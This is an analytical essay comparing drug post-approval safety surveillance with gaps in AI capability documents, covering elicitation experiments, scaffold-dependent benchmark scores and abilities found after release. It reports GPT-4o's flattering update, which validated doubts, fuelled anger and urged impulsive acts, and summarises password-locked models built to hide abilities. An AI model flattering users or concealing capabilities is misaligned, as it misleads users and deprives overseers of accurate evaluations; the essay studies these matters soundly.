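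The FDA approved the drug the following month. It had also looked at side-effect reports from Germany and France, where telithromycin was already on sale, and found no signal of acute liver failure. It treated the lack of a signal as confirmation that the drug was safe. David Graham objected that those data could not have revealed the problem, in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that The Pump Handle (2006) quotes.

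Ketek's first label mentioned the risk to the liver but understated it. Patient Care's *Hepatoxicity Warning Added to Ketek Label* says the original caution was about rare but generally reversible liver dysfunction. That agreed with the controlled trials, in which 0.07% of patients developed hepatitis and recovered.

In June 2005, about a year after Ketek's launch, FDA staff reviewed 421 reports of all kinds, including 28 of liver problems, according to FDA's *Safety Synopsis for December 14-15, 2006 Ketek Advisory Committee* (2006). They judged the liver cases consistent with the label and saw no need for a major change, but suggested stating more prominently that liver dysfunction could be severe. Their disproportionality analysis of US data flagged loss of consciousness and blurred vision, but not liver injury. The company added fainting to the label's precautions that November.

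On January 20, 2006, the FDA alerted the public to a journal article about three patients with serious liver toxicity. Doctors had also reported these cases directly to the FDA. The evidence was still hard to interpret because, according to researchers quoted in Healio (2006), eight of the ten patients with liver cases in the FDA's database had also been taking other drugs.

FDA staff had counted five cases of acute liver failure through December 2005 and 12 by April 2006. Four of the 12 patients had died and one had received a liver transplant. The median time to the onset of injury was four days. About 5.2 million prescriptions had been dispensed, so the reporting rate was 23 cases per 10 million prescriptions, three to four times the rate for two other antibiotics, moxifloxacin and gatifloxacin. FDA staff warned against reading these as rates of harm, since trends in reporting can make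 them differ. But the rise in reports worried them, and in May they recommended a bold or boxed warning.

Telithromycin's label changed in June 2006, 26 months after approval, to include a bold warning of liver failure and severe liver injury. Some cases were fatal, and some occurred after only a few doses. FDA's *Telithromycin (marketed as Ketek) Information* (2006) records another revision in February 2007, which removed two of the drug's three approved uses, bronchitis and sinusitis, and strengthened the liver warning again. It also added a boxed warning and barred people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, from taking the drug. The company later withdrew telithromycin from the US market, as *Analyzing the Mechanisms Behind Macrolide Antibiotic-Induced Liver Injury* recounts.

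Study 3014 would probably have missed liver failure even without the fraud. Twelve cases were reported in 5.2 million prescriptions, or about one in 430,000. By the rule of three, a trial would need 1.3 million patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that rate. If doctors reported only one case in ten, it would still need 130,000. However, without the fraud, the trial might have shown milder liver injuries, which are more common and could have justified a stronger caution at launch.

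Hashiguchi and colleagues calculated when two statistical scores would have flagged severe liver injury with telithromycin. The PRR crossed its threshold 21 to 23 months after launch, in the same quarter as the FDA's public advisory. The reporting odds ratio crossed its threshold one quarter earlier. Late reports accounted for much of the delay. The median time from the start of the injury to the FDA receiving the report was 327.5 days before the advisory and 16 days after it. If every late report had arrived within 15 days of the injury, both scores would have crossed their thresholds 9 to 11 months after launch.

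The same study covered five other drugs. Side effects listed on the label at launch produced a signal within 2 to 10 months, while unlisted ones took 18 to 44 months. One likely reason is that doctors are quicker to recognise and report side effects listed on the label. If so, leaving a side effect off the label delays its detection. Six drugs are too few to establish this, and Hashiguchi and colleagues chose side effects that had received heavy media coverage, but the gap in timing was large.

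### More harm or better surveillance

Doshi gives two possible explanations for the higher rate of label changes among expedited drugs. Hurried reviewers may have overlooked harms that emerged later in patients, or the FDA may have monitored these drugs more closely, in which case the extra changes are good news. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers on the 222-drug study, saw the safety communications in that study as a sign of careful monitoring. The Hospitalist quotes him as concluding that the FDA "is doing a good job of following newly approved drugs". Doshi is sceptical of this explanation for expedited drugs, because priority review does not require additional monitoring after approval.

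The number of drug warnings depends on which regulator issues them. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compared four national regulators on 53 drugs that had received a safety communication or been withdrawn in at least one of their countries. The French regulator had acted on 50 of the drugs, the British on 45, the Dutch on 44 and the Spanish on 21. Spanish records alone would therefore have revealed fewer than half as many problem drugs as French records. Counting the entries in an AI system card's change log has the same weakness, since a developer that never looks for errors will have a short log.

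Not every new warning is correct. The stop-smoking drug varenicline went on sale in 2006 with no mention of suicidal behaviour on its label. After reports of such behaviour accumulated, the FDA issued an advisory in November 2007, and the company added a warning in January 2008. The drug later carried a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects. The FDA also required the company to run a trial comparing varenicline with another smoking drug, nicotine patches and a placebo. Racoosin (2025) reports that serious psychiatric events were similarly common in all the groups, both for people with a history of psychiatric illness and for people without one, and that the FDA removed the boxed warning. A study that counts boxed warnings when the FDA adds them would still record this one as a discovery of harm.

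Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Of the 67 changes to boxed warnings that Mostaghim and colleagues read closely, only three described a reduced risk. Reversals were more frequent in *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (2025), which followed 37 cancer drugs for ten years. Fourteen of the drugs gained at least one new boxed warning, and the number of boxed warnings fell for four. It is hard to tell from these counts whether early warnings are usually right, because the FDA can add a warning based on reports, while removing one may take a large and expensive trial.

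Many label changes also contain little that is new, so counting them overstates the number of discoveries. Harpaz and colleagues extracted 975 combinations of drug, side effect and label section from the FDA's safety updates for 2013. They kept only those that were new that year, hard to dispute and suitable for testing detection software, which left 91. Some of the others were rejected for technical reasons, so the share of new discoveries is higher than 91 in 975.

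*Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* (2026) compared the first reports of randomised trials with later reports of the same trials. The first reports systematically underestimated how much more harmful the new drug was than the comparison treatment. If the early figures had merely been imprecise, later ones should have moved up about as often as down. More vigilant regulators cannot explain the bias, because it appears in the trial results themselves, although the study covers only cancer drugs. The paper recommends that doctors treat the toxicity rates available at approval as minimums, and that regulators schedule safety updates according to how much patients have used a drug rather than by the calendar.

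## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change how it is used

Regulators mostly learn what a drug label missed by waiting for reports about patients. AI researchers can find gaps in a capability document sooner, by using a finished model in two different ways on the same tasks and comparing the scores. The model doesn't change, so the difference in scores should come from how they used it.

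Researchers can vary the prompt, the scaffold, the tools or the amount of computation. Some also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model is no longer strictly fixed, but many users can afford it and studies often include it.

Both runs need the same tasks and the same version of the model. Outsiders can confirm that the version is the same only if the developer has published the weights. Short tests are also noisy, because each problem in a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 percentage points.

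If a model scores 40% with one set-up and 70% with another, a capability document that reports only the 40% understates the model's score with the second set-up by 30 points. These experiments therefore measure how large a documentation gap can be, but not how often real documents have one, because the developer may already have tested with the better set-up. Researchers also have more reason to publish a set-up that worked than one that didn't.

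Even the better score may be well below what the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in models so that they knew what there was to find. They trained the models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered it fully, though an ability that nobody knows to look for may be harder to find.

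### Gains measured in training compute

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a general knowledge quiz are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit. They asked how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with the help of some enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would need C′ to reach that score, then

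compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

One example in the survey is Toolformer, a fairly small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training.

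Davidson and colleagues took their estimates from results in other papers, without running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. An enhancement that matches 20 times the training on one test isn't necessarily as useful as that much training, which would help with nearly everything, because it may help with only one kind of task, as a calculator does with sums. They suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by starting protective measures before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level.

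The survey is now mainly of historical interest. The enhancements it covered included asking a model to think step by step and letting it browse the web. Goemans and colleagues observe that many standard tools and prompting schemes have become ubiquitous, so a developer testing a model today would probably use them. Newer experiments are therefore better evidence of what a current document might miss.

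### More computation for a small model

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, tested one way of spending more computation on each problem. Their main subject was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model with published weights. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 separate solutions to a problem.
2. A program draws 16 random groups of four from these solutions.
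3. The model reads the problem and one group, and writes an improved solution. It does this for every group, which gives 16 new solutions.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps, for about 160 solutions in all, and picks one of the last 16 at random as the answer.

The model gets no outside help or feedback on which solutions are right. The method can work because a solution with a wrong answer may still contain correct steps that the model can reuse.

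On AIME-25, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the model's score rose from 43.9% to 73.2%, or from about 13 problems to 22. This small model then scored level with much larger ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, that did not use the procedure.

Most of that improvement did not require a new method. Venkatraman and colleagues also tried majority voting, in which the model answers many times and the most common answer is chosen. With the same number of attempts, voting scored 68.3%, achieving about five-sixths of the full gain. Researchers had published majority voting by 2023, so anyone testing the model before its release could have used it. On HMMT-25, a harder set of maths problems, voting produced only about two-fifths of the gain, so a tester who relied on it would have missed the rest.

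The gain also depended heavily on the kind of task. With the same model and procedure, it was 29 points on AIME-25, 20 on HMMT-25, 7 on a programming test and under 6 on a test of graduate-level knowledge, where voting did slightly better than the new method. This variation is more evidence against adding one fixed margin to every score.

Venkatraman and colleagues also tracked how often at least one solution in a batch was right. On the maths problems, this figure stayed fairly stable from round to round, while the accuracy of a single solution rose towards it. The procedure seems to have spread correct solutions through the batch more than it solved problems the model couldn't already solve. This is like a drug effect that was present from the start but that the first trial was too small to show.

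Better models do not always benefit more from a scaffold. After further training of the usual kind, which rewards correct single answers, Qwen did worse with the procedure than the original model on four of five tests. Training the model to combine solutions fixed this. A developer who compares two versions by their single answers could therefore pick the one that does worse in a customer's scaffold.

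### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

In 2026, ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize, showed the size of these effects on a leading model. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with a human baseline.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the scaffold, ARC Prize's official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest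 part.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from move to move and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its explanation is plausible. It had trained its models to work with both settings and already used them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

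ARC Prize then began testing with two set-ups. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives scores for the same model at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

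| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |

The adapter also reduced the cost of the test at maximum effort, from about $26,100 to about $17,300. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. For this model and these games, keeping earlier work mattered more than increasing the reasoning effort on each move.

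The next version scored higher in both set-ups, but the two scores were still far apart. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on November 17, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score with a provider adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The difference of about 30 points is smaller than GPT-6 Astra's, but that doesn't mean the set-up matters less, because scores can't exceed 100% and the difference has to shrink as the standard score rises.

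It isn't obvious which score belongs in a capability document. The 100% is closer to what people get from OpenAI's own products, but a company that builds its own software around the model and discards the reasoning might get closer to 70%. Whichever score the document reports, it should also describe the set-up that produced it.

A scaffold can raise a score by containing hints about the test, which would reveal little about the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who rules out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost. He concedes that using different settings for different companies' models creates "a potential parity issue".

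News reports often compared scores from different set-ups. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, so about 55 points of the apparent 92-point jump came with the new model and about 37 with the change of set-up. The adapter might have helped Sol by a different amount, so the split might be different if the set-up were changed before the model.

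### Retesting the flaws that Claude Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reported that it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one unnoticed for 27 years. Two security companies then tested whether models already on public sale could find some of the same flaws. If so, those models had an important ability that few people had noticed.

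Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the tests at the first company, AISLE. The company isolated the code relevant to the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and asked eight small, cheap models to assess it. All eight recognised one of the flaws, a 17-year-old error in an operating system. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one).

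One model fully explained a subtler flaw, while another declared the code containing it secure. No model was reliably the best, since the one that explained the flaw failed an easier exercise in which code looked dangerous but was safe.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports much weaker results. Semgrep gave five models the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability, with eight attempts each. On the flaw that all of AISLE's models had recognised, only 2 of the 40 attempts put the right function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) first. Both came from GPT-5.4, and neither was completely correct. On the subtler flaw, only 1 of 40 attempts put the right function first.

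AISLE asked models to judge one suspicious piece of code, while Semgrep asked them to search a file for it. Semgrep showed how much this difference matters by repeating its test with only the relevant function. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read the whole file, it never put the first flaw at the top of its report, although it reached the right function in seven of eight attempts. Given the function alone, it identified the nature of the flaw all eight times. This is the cleanest comparison in the dispute because Semgrep kept the same model and changed only how much code the model had to read.

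The subtler flaw was harder to identify, even when the models were given only the function that contained it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in all eight attempts, and Opus explained it fully once.

Other differences make the companies' results hard to compare directly. They tested mostly different models, and Semgrep had a stricter standard for a correct answer. AISLE also told its models something about where the code's input came from. Fort calls this architectural context, while Semgrep argues that AISLE's prompts gave away how the flaw worked. AISLE published its transcripts, so readers can judge the prompts for themselves.

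Recognising a flaw is also less useful if the model reports flaws in sound code. After a reader raised this problem, AISLE tested six models on the first function before and after its developers had repaired it, running each model three times on each version. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the broken version, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version, which had none.

Some rough arithmetic shows what that would do to a search. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and one of them is flawed. A model that always flags the flawed function, and also flags two-thirds of the sound ones, produces 1 correct alarm and 666 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

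1/(1 + 666) ≈ 0.15%

The true false alarm rate would probably be lower, because the repaired function closely resembles the broken one and AISLE's prompt invited the models to look for problems. But even a rate of 5% would give about 50 false alarms for each real one, and a person or other software would have to check every alarm.

Both companies sell security products, and each reached a conclusion that suits its business. Fort argues that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which is what AISLE builds. Semgrep found that models do better when conventional software first picks out the suspicious code, a result it calls "not unwelcome to Semgrep". The two conclusions are compatible, and Semgrep's comparison of whole files with single functions supports both. But neither company tested Mythos, so neither could measure how much of Anthropic's success came from the model and how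 much from the scaffold and the money spent on the search.

In June, the research group Epoch AI published a more independent assessment, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separates finding flaws from exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, and concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had seen little difference from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they looked at scores from an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

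The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded across 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of free use to the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and produced four false alarms. The maintainers had already used other AI tools on the code.

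Epoch AI therefore leaves open how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thinks the model's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. AISLE's test of the repaired code supports this view, since most of the cheap models could recognise the flaw but could not reliably tell when it had been fixed.

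## Cases in which abilities and behaviours were found after release

Experiments on a fixed model measure how much a capability document could miss. Researchers have to look at individual cases to find out what real documents have missed. Like a medical case report on one patient, each case can show that something happened, but not how often it happens.

### Step-by-step prompting

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to questions made text-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, more accurate without any change to the model. The sentence contains no information about arithmetic, but accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, another set of word problems.

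The method used two prompts. The first included the added sentence, which led the model to write out its reasoning. The second repeated the question and the reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program then took the first number in the model's reply as the answer.

In some tests, much of the apparent gain from step-by-step prompting came from how the program collected answers. One test asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had either flipped it or left it alone, and step-by-step prompting raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so 12.8% probably means that many replies didn't fit the format the program expected. When the program used a plainer phrase, "The answer is", to get the final answer, the score rose only from 53.8% to 87.8%. The plainer phrase made little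 difference on MultiArith, where the score still rose from 22.7% to 79.3%. With that phrase, step-by-step prompting gave no benefit on two tests of common sense.

In this case, the incomplete account was a body of research papers, not a system card. Researchers usually put a few solved examples in the prompt, and Kojima and colleagues point out that the paper that introduced step-by-step reasoning reported no scores without them. Their own one-sentence prompt didn't bring out everything the model could do either. On MultiArith, the model scored 33.8% with eight ordinary examples and 93.0% with eight that had the reasoning written out. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used a program to search for better wording and found a longer sentence that scored 82.0%.

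Developers have since built the technique into their models. OpenAI (2025) explains in the o3 system card that it trains models of this kind to produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer. Anyone who tests one gets step-by-step reasoning without asking for it.

### Chess

On September 18, 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes as a language model designed just to write English text. The same day, Slatton (2023) reported that it played chess at an Elo rating of around 1800. It beat the chess program Stockfish set to a rating of 1700, lost respectably to it at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move.

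Slatton had earlier tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, expecting a rating of up to about 1000. The bot lost badly to a program that looks only one move ahead, even when the prompt described the board. Slatton concluded that only the models trained for conversation had failed. The new model continues whatever text it receives, including a list of chess moves. Since the model and the style of prompt had both changed, the case doesn't establish that GPT-4 could have played as well as the new model.

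*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* was written to correct an underestimate, and argued that ChatGPT could play chess at a rating of around 1000 if people prompted it correctly. Its author later added a note saying that the post was out of date and understated the ability, and gave a rating of 1800 to 2000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

OpenAI may have been less surprised than its users. Willison (2024) quotes a paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, three months after the release, which disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games, all with players rated 1800 or higher. The smaller model's data may have been different, but users would have known to try chess if OpenAI had mentioned it in a capability document.

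Chess has since become a common test, and testers expect the prompt to affect how well a model plays. Willison describes experiments in which people improved a model's play by giving it three examples and by having it repeat the whole game so far before choosing a move.

### Locating photographs with o3

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, with a 33-page system card that also covered a smaller model, o4-mini. Two of the card's tests were about pictures of people. They measured whether the model would refuse to identify someone, and whether it would refuse to guess at things a picture cannot show, such as a woman's job. None of the tests in the card measured how well the model could work out where a photograph was taken.

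Users found that ability within a day. On April 17, BGR (2025) reported that they were using the new models to identify where photographs were taken. The models zoomed in on, cropped and rotated pictures to find clues such as shop signs and menus. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* suggested that OpenAI had inadvertently tuned the models for this.

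OpenAI had known since at least 2023 about a weaker form of the ability to work out where a photograph was taken. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) includes a test of this ability on public sets of photographs. The company warned there that the ability could reveal the whereabouts of people who did not want to be found, and added that the model generally identified locations no more precisely than the city. Less than two years later the ability had improved, but the new model's card did not include the test.

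Only rough evidence exists on how much it had improved. Willison (2025) describes a contest between o3 and Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game of working out where a street photograph was taken. Over five rounds o3 narrowly won on points, although Patterson made the better guess in three of them. Patterson also put false coordinates into some image files, and o3 flagged that they pointed to suburban Bangkok while the picture looked like the Andes. Five rounds against one player is a very small sample, but Willison also reports that Eliot Higgins of the investigative group Bellingcat found that models had improved dramatically at this since his group tested them in 2023.

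heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* attributes the improvement to closer examination of parts of the image, combined with web searches. The gain therefore came partly from the model and partly from its tools. OpenAI shipped both together, so its own testers could have measured the combination. The closest of the four kinds of error is a missed ability, except that OpenAI had already thought of the test.

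By April 18 OpenAI was describing the ability as useful. In a statement reprinted in PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025), it named "identifying locations in emergency response" as one benefit of visual reasoning and said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private information. A month later, at a demonstration of geospatial uses of its models, an OpenAI speaker said the company was in the "very, very early stages of figuring out what these models can do", according to Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025). The card still has its launch date and includes no test of whether the models can identify where a photo was taken.

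### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In the same month, OpenAI changed the behaviour of GPT-4o, which had been available in ChatGPT since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

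OpenAI writes system cards for big launches, but it published only release notes for this update, and it admits they did not contain enough information about the changes. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

Part of training a model is scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting flattery.

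OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' approval and released the update.

A larger trial would probably not have helped, because a bigger sample cannot make up for checks that miss almost every case of a problem. People often like flattery, so the trial rewarded much the same thing as the new part of the training score, and more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

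This is OpenAI's own account, written a week after the event. Its admission that it overrode its testers' doubts is the most believable part, since a company has little reason to invent something that makes it look bad. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch, and to publish known limitations even for small updates.

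### A proof from GPT-5.4 Pro

In April 2026 an amateur used a public model to prove a conjecture that specialists had failed to prove. He was Liam Price, aged 23, who had no advanced training in mathematics, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. He gave GPT-5.4 Pro the problem in a single prompt and, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), added no other information. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model took about 80 minutes to find the proof and another 30 to write it up.

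The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {4, 6, 12} is not. Each set A has a score:

f(A) = the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in A

Paul Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in the 1960s that if every number in the set is at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best earlier upper bound on the score was about 1.399. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives a full proof based on the model's idea.

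The idea is to build a random chain of numbers. The chain moves from a number n to n/q with probability log p / log n, where q divides n and is a power of a prime p. From 12 it can divide by 2, 4 or 3, with probabilities of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. Every number in the chain divides the numbers before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them (apart from 1, where every chain ends). If the chain runs in reverse, upwards from 1, it passes through a large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a). The probabilities for all members of a primitive set cannot add up to more than 1, and for large numbers their sum is almost exactly the score.

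The mathematician Terence Tao told Scientific American that earlier researchers had all started the same way and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem, called the model's raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to understand it. But Alexeev and colleagues, who include Price, Tao and Lichtman, credit the initial proof to an autonomous run of the model. A similar run proved another conjecture from 1966. The company Math Inc. put a version of the first proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

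OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, together with GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* notes that only Thinking had a system card, and that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own since at least o3-pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Research mathematics is not one of them. OpenAI updated the card on April 24, but the section it changed was about how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning.

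GPT-5.4 Pro was already known to be good at mathematics. Before its release, Epoch AI had tested it on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, where it scored 50% on the three easier tiers and 38% on the hardest. Price added evidence that the model could produce an original proof that experts had failed to find.

Some of that ability may also come from extra computation rather than the model itself. OpenAI described the Pro version of GPT-5 as the ordinary thinking model with a setting that makes it work on a problem in parallel. If GPT-5.4 Pro works the same way, the proof is partly a result of that extra computation, and OpenAI could have measured the gain before release.

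### The cases side by side

| Case | Account at release | Later finding | Time to discovery | What changed | Was the account revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, text-davinci-002 | Papers that tested with ordinary examples | 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith | Tests ran in April and May 2022 | Prompt | Later papers and models adopted the technique |
| Chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Slatton's earlier finding that GPT could not play | About 1800 Elo | Same day | Model and prompt | Slatton published a correction |
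| Photo location, o3 | No test in the card; a 2023 card put an older model's limit at the city | Narrow win over a strong player | One day | Model and tools | Card still bears its launch date |
| Flattery, GPT-4o | Thin release notes | Flattery and encouragement of impulsive acts | Two days after full release | Model | OpenAI published an explanation and withdrew the update |
| Original proof, GPT-5.4 Pro | No card of its own | Proof of a conjecture from the 1960s | Under two months | User and problem | Thinking card updated on another subject |

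Testers could have found the first four with a modest number of trials if they had known what to look for. Running their existing tests more times would not have revealed them. It is harder to judge whether a modest number of trials would have produced the proof, because nobody has reported how often GPT-5.4 Pro fails at the same problem.

OpenAI's standard caveat was little help to readers. The company's cards for o3 and GPT-5.4 Thinking both describe the results of its tests for dangerous abilities as a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or other scaffolds might produce higher results. The caveat is accurate, but it applies equally to every ability, so it would not have led anyone to test the models on street photographs or number theory.

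The discoveries came within hours, days or weeks, whereas among new drugs that had a safety event, the median time to the first was 4.2 years. Part of this difference arises because a developer may withdraw a model after a year or two, and then nobody records a discovery that would have taken users four years to make. OpenAI's o3, for example, is no longer in production, according to a notice on the later web copy of its card.

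### The missing denominator

All five cases became well known because they were striking, so we can't tell from them how often capability documents are wrong. Nobody has a list of the models whose users looked hard and found nothing new. We also can't tell which kind of error is most common, because people readily share a clever prompt, while a company that finds a model worse than advertised at reading invoices may tell no one.

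Several of the discoveries seem less significant on closer inspection. OpenAI had already tested photo location in 2023, and its testers had already sensed something wrong with GPT-4o. The proof may have depended heavily on the Pro setting, just as the results of retesting public models on software flaws depended on how much code the testers supplied. The step-by-step case is the clearest, because the same model was used with only one sentence changed, but it is also the oldest.

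In January 2026 Tao confirmed that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved a different Erdős problem, and called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open one. The Decoder, which reported this, also described a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record attempts to solve Erdős problems with AI, giving a partial count of failures as well as successes. Only 1% to 2% of attempts succeeded, mostly on easier problems. Tao warned that people rarely publish failures, while successes go viral.

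Suppose 100 people each try a different problem, and each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.985^100 ≈ 78%

The public would then probably hear about one or two proofs and none of the 98 or 99 failures. Those proofs would be real but a poor guide to what the next user should expect. The 1% to 2% success rate applies to the models and problems people had tried by January, and newer models may do much better.

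### What a register would have to record

Drug researchers can calculate how often problems emerge after approval because they start from a complete list. The study of 222 new drugs included every one the FDA approved over ten years, whether or not anything went wrong. An AI register would have to list every model released in some period, including those without a card, before anyone knew which would show unexpected abilities or behaviours.

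The register would also need a rule for what counts as a model. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. If the register treats these as one product, the flattering update counts as a failure of GPT-4o. If it treats each update as a new product, most of them may have no recorded problem, and the share of products with a problem falls. Counting each update separately seems better, since the fault was in one update and went away when that update was removed.

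For each version, the register needs the dates when the developer released and withdrew it. Suppose 50 versions spend a combined 75 years in service, and 15 of them have at least one serious discovery, for 24 discoveries in all. (The numbers are invented.) The share affected is 15/50 = 30%, close to the 32% for new drugs. But the rate is

24/75 = 0.32 discoveries per model-year

The 222 drugs had 123 safety events. If each drug had been on the market for the median time of almost 12 years, the total would be about 2,600 drug-years, or roughly 0.05 events per drug per year. The two shares are nearly equal, but the invented models produce surprises at more than six times that rate.

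Someone must also keep a copy of each document as it stood on release day, because developers edit their pages. The dates on those pages are not always reliable. OpenAI's web copy of the o3 card is dated March 1, 2024, more than a year before the model came out. A researcher who measured from that date would conclude that users took 13 months to find an ability they found within a day of release.

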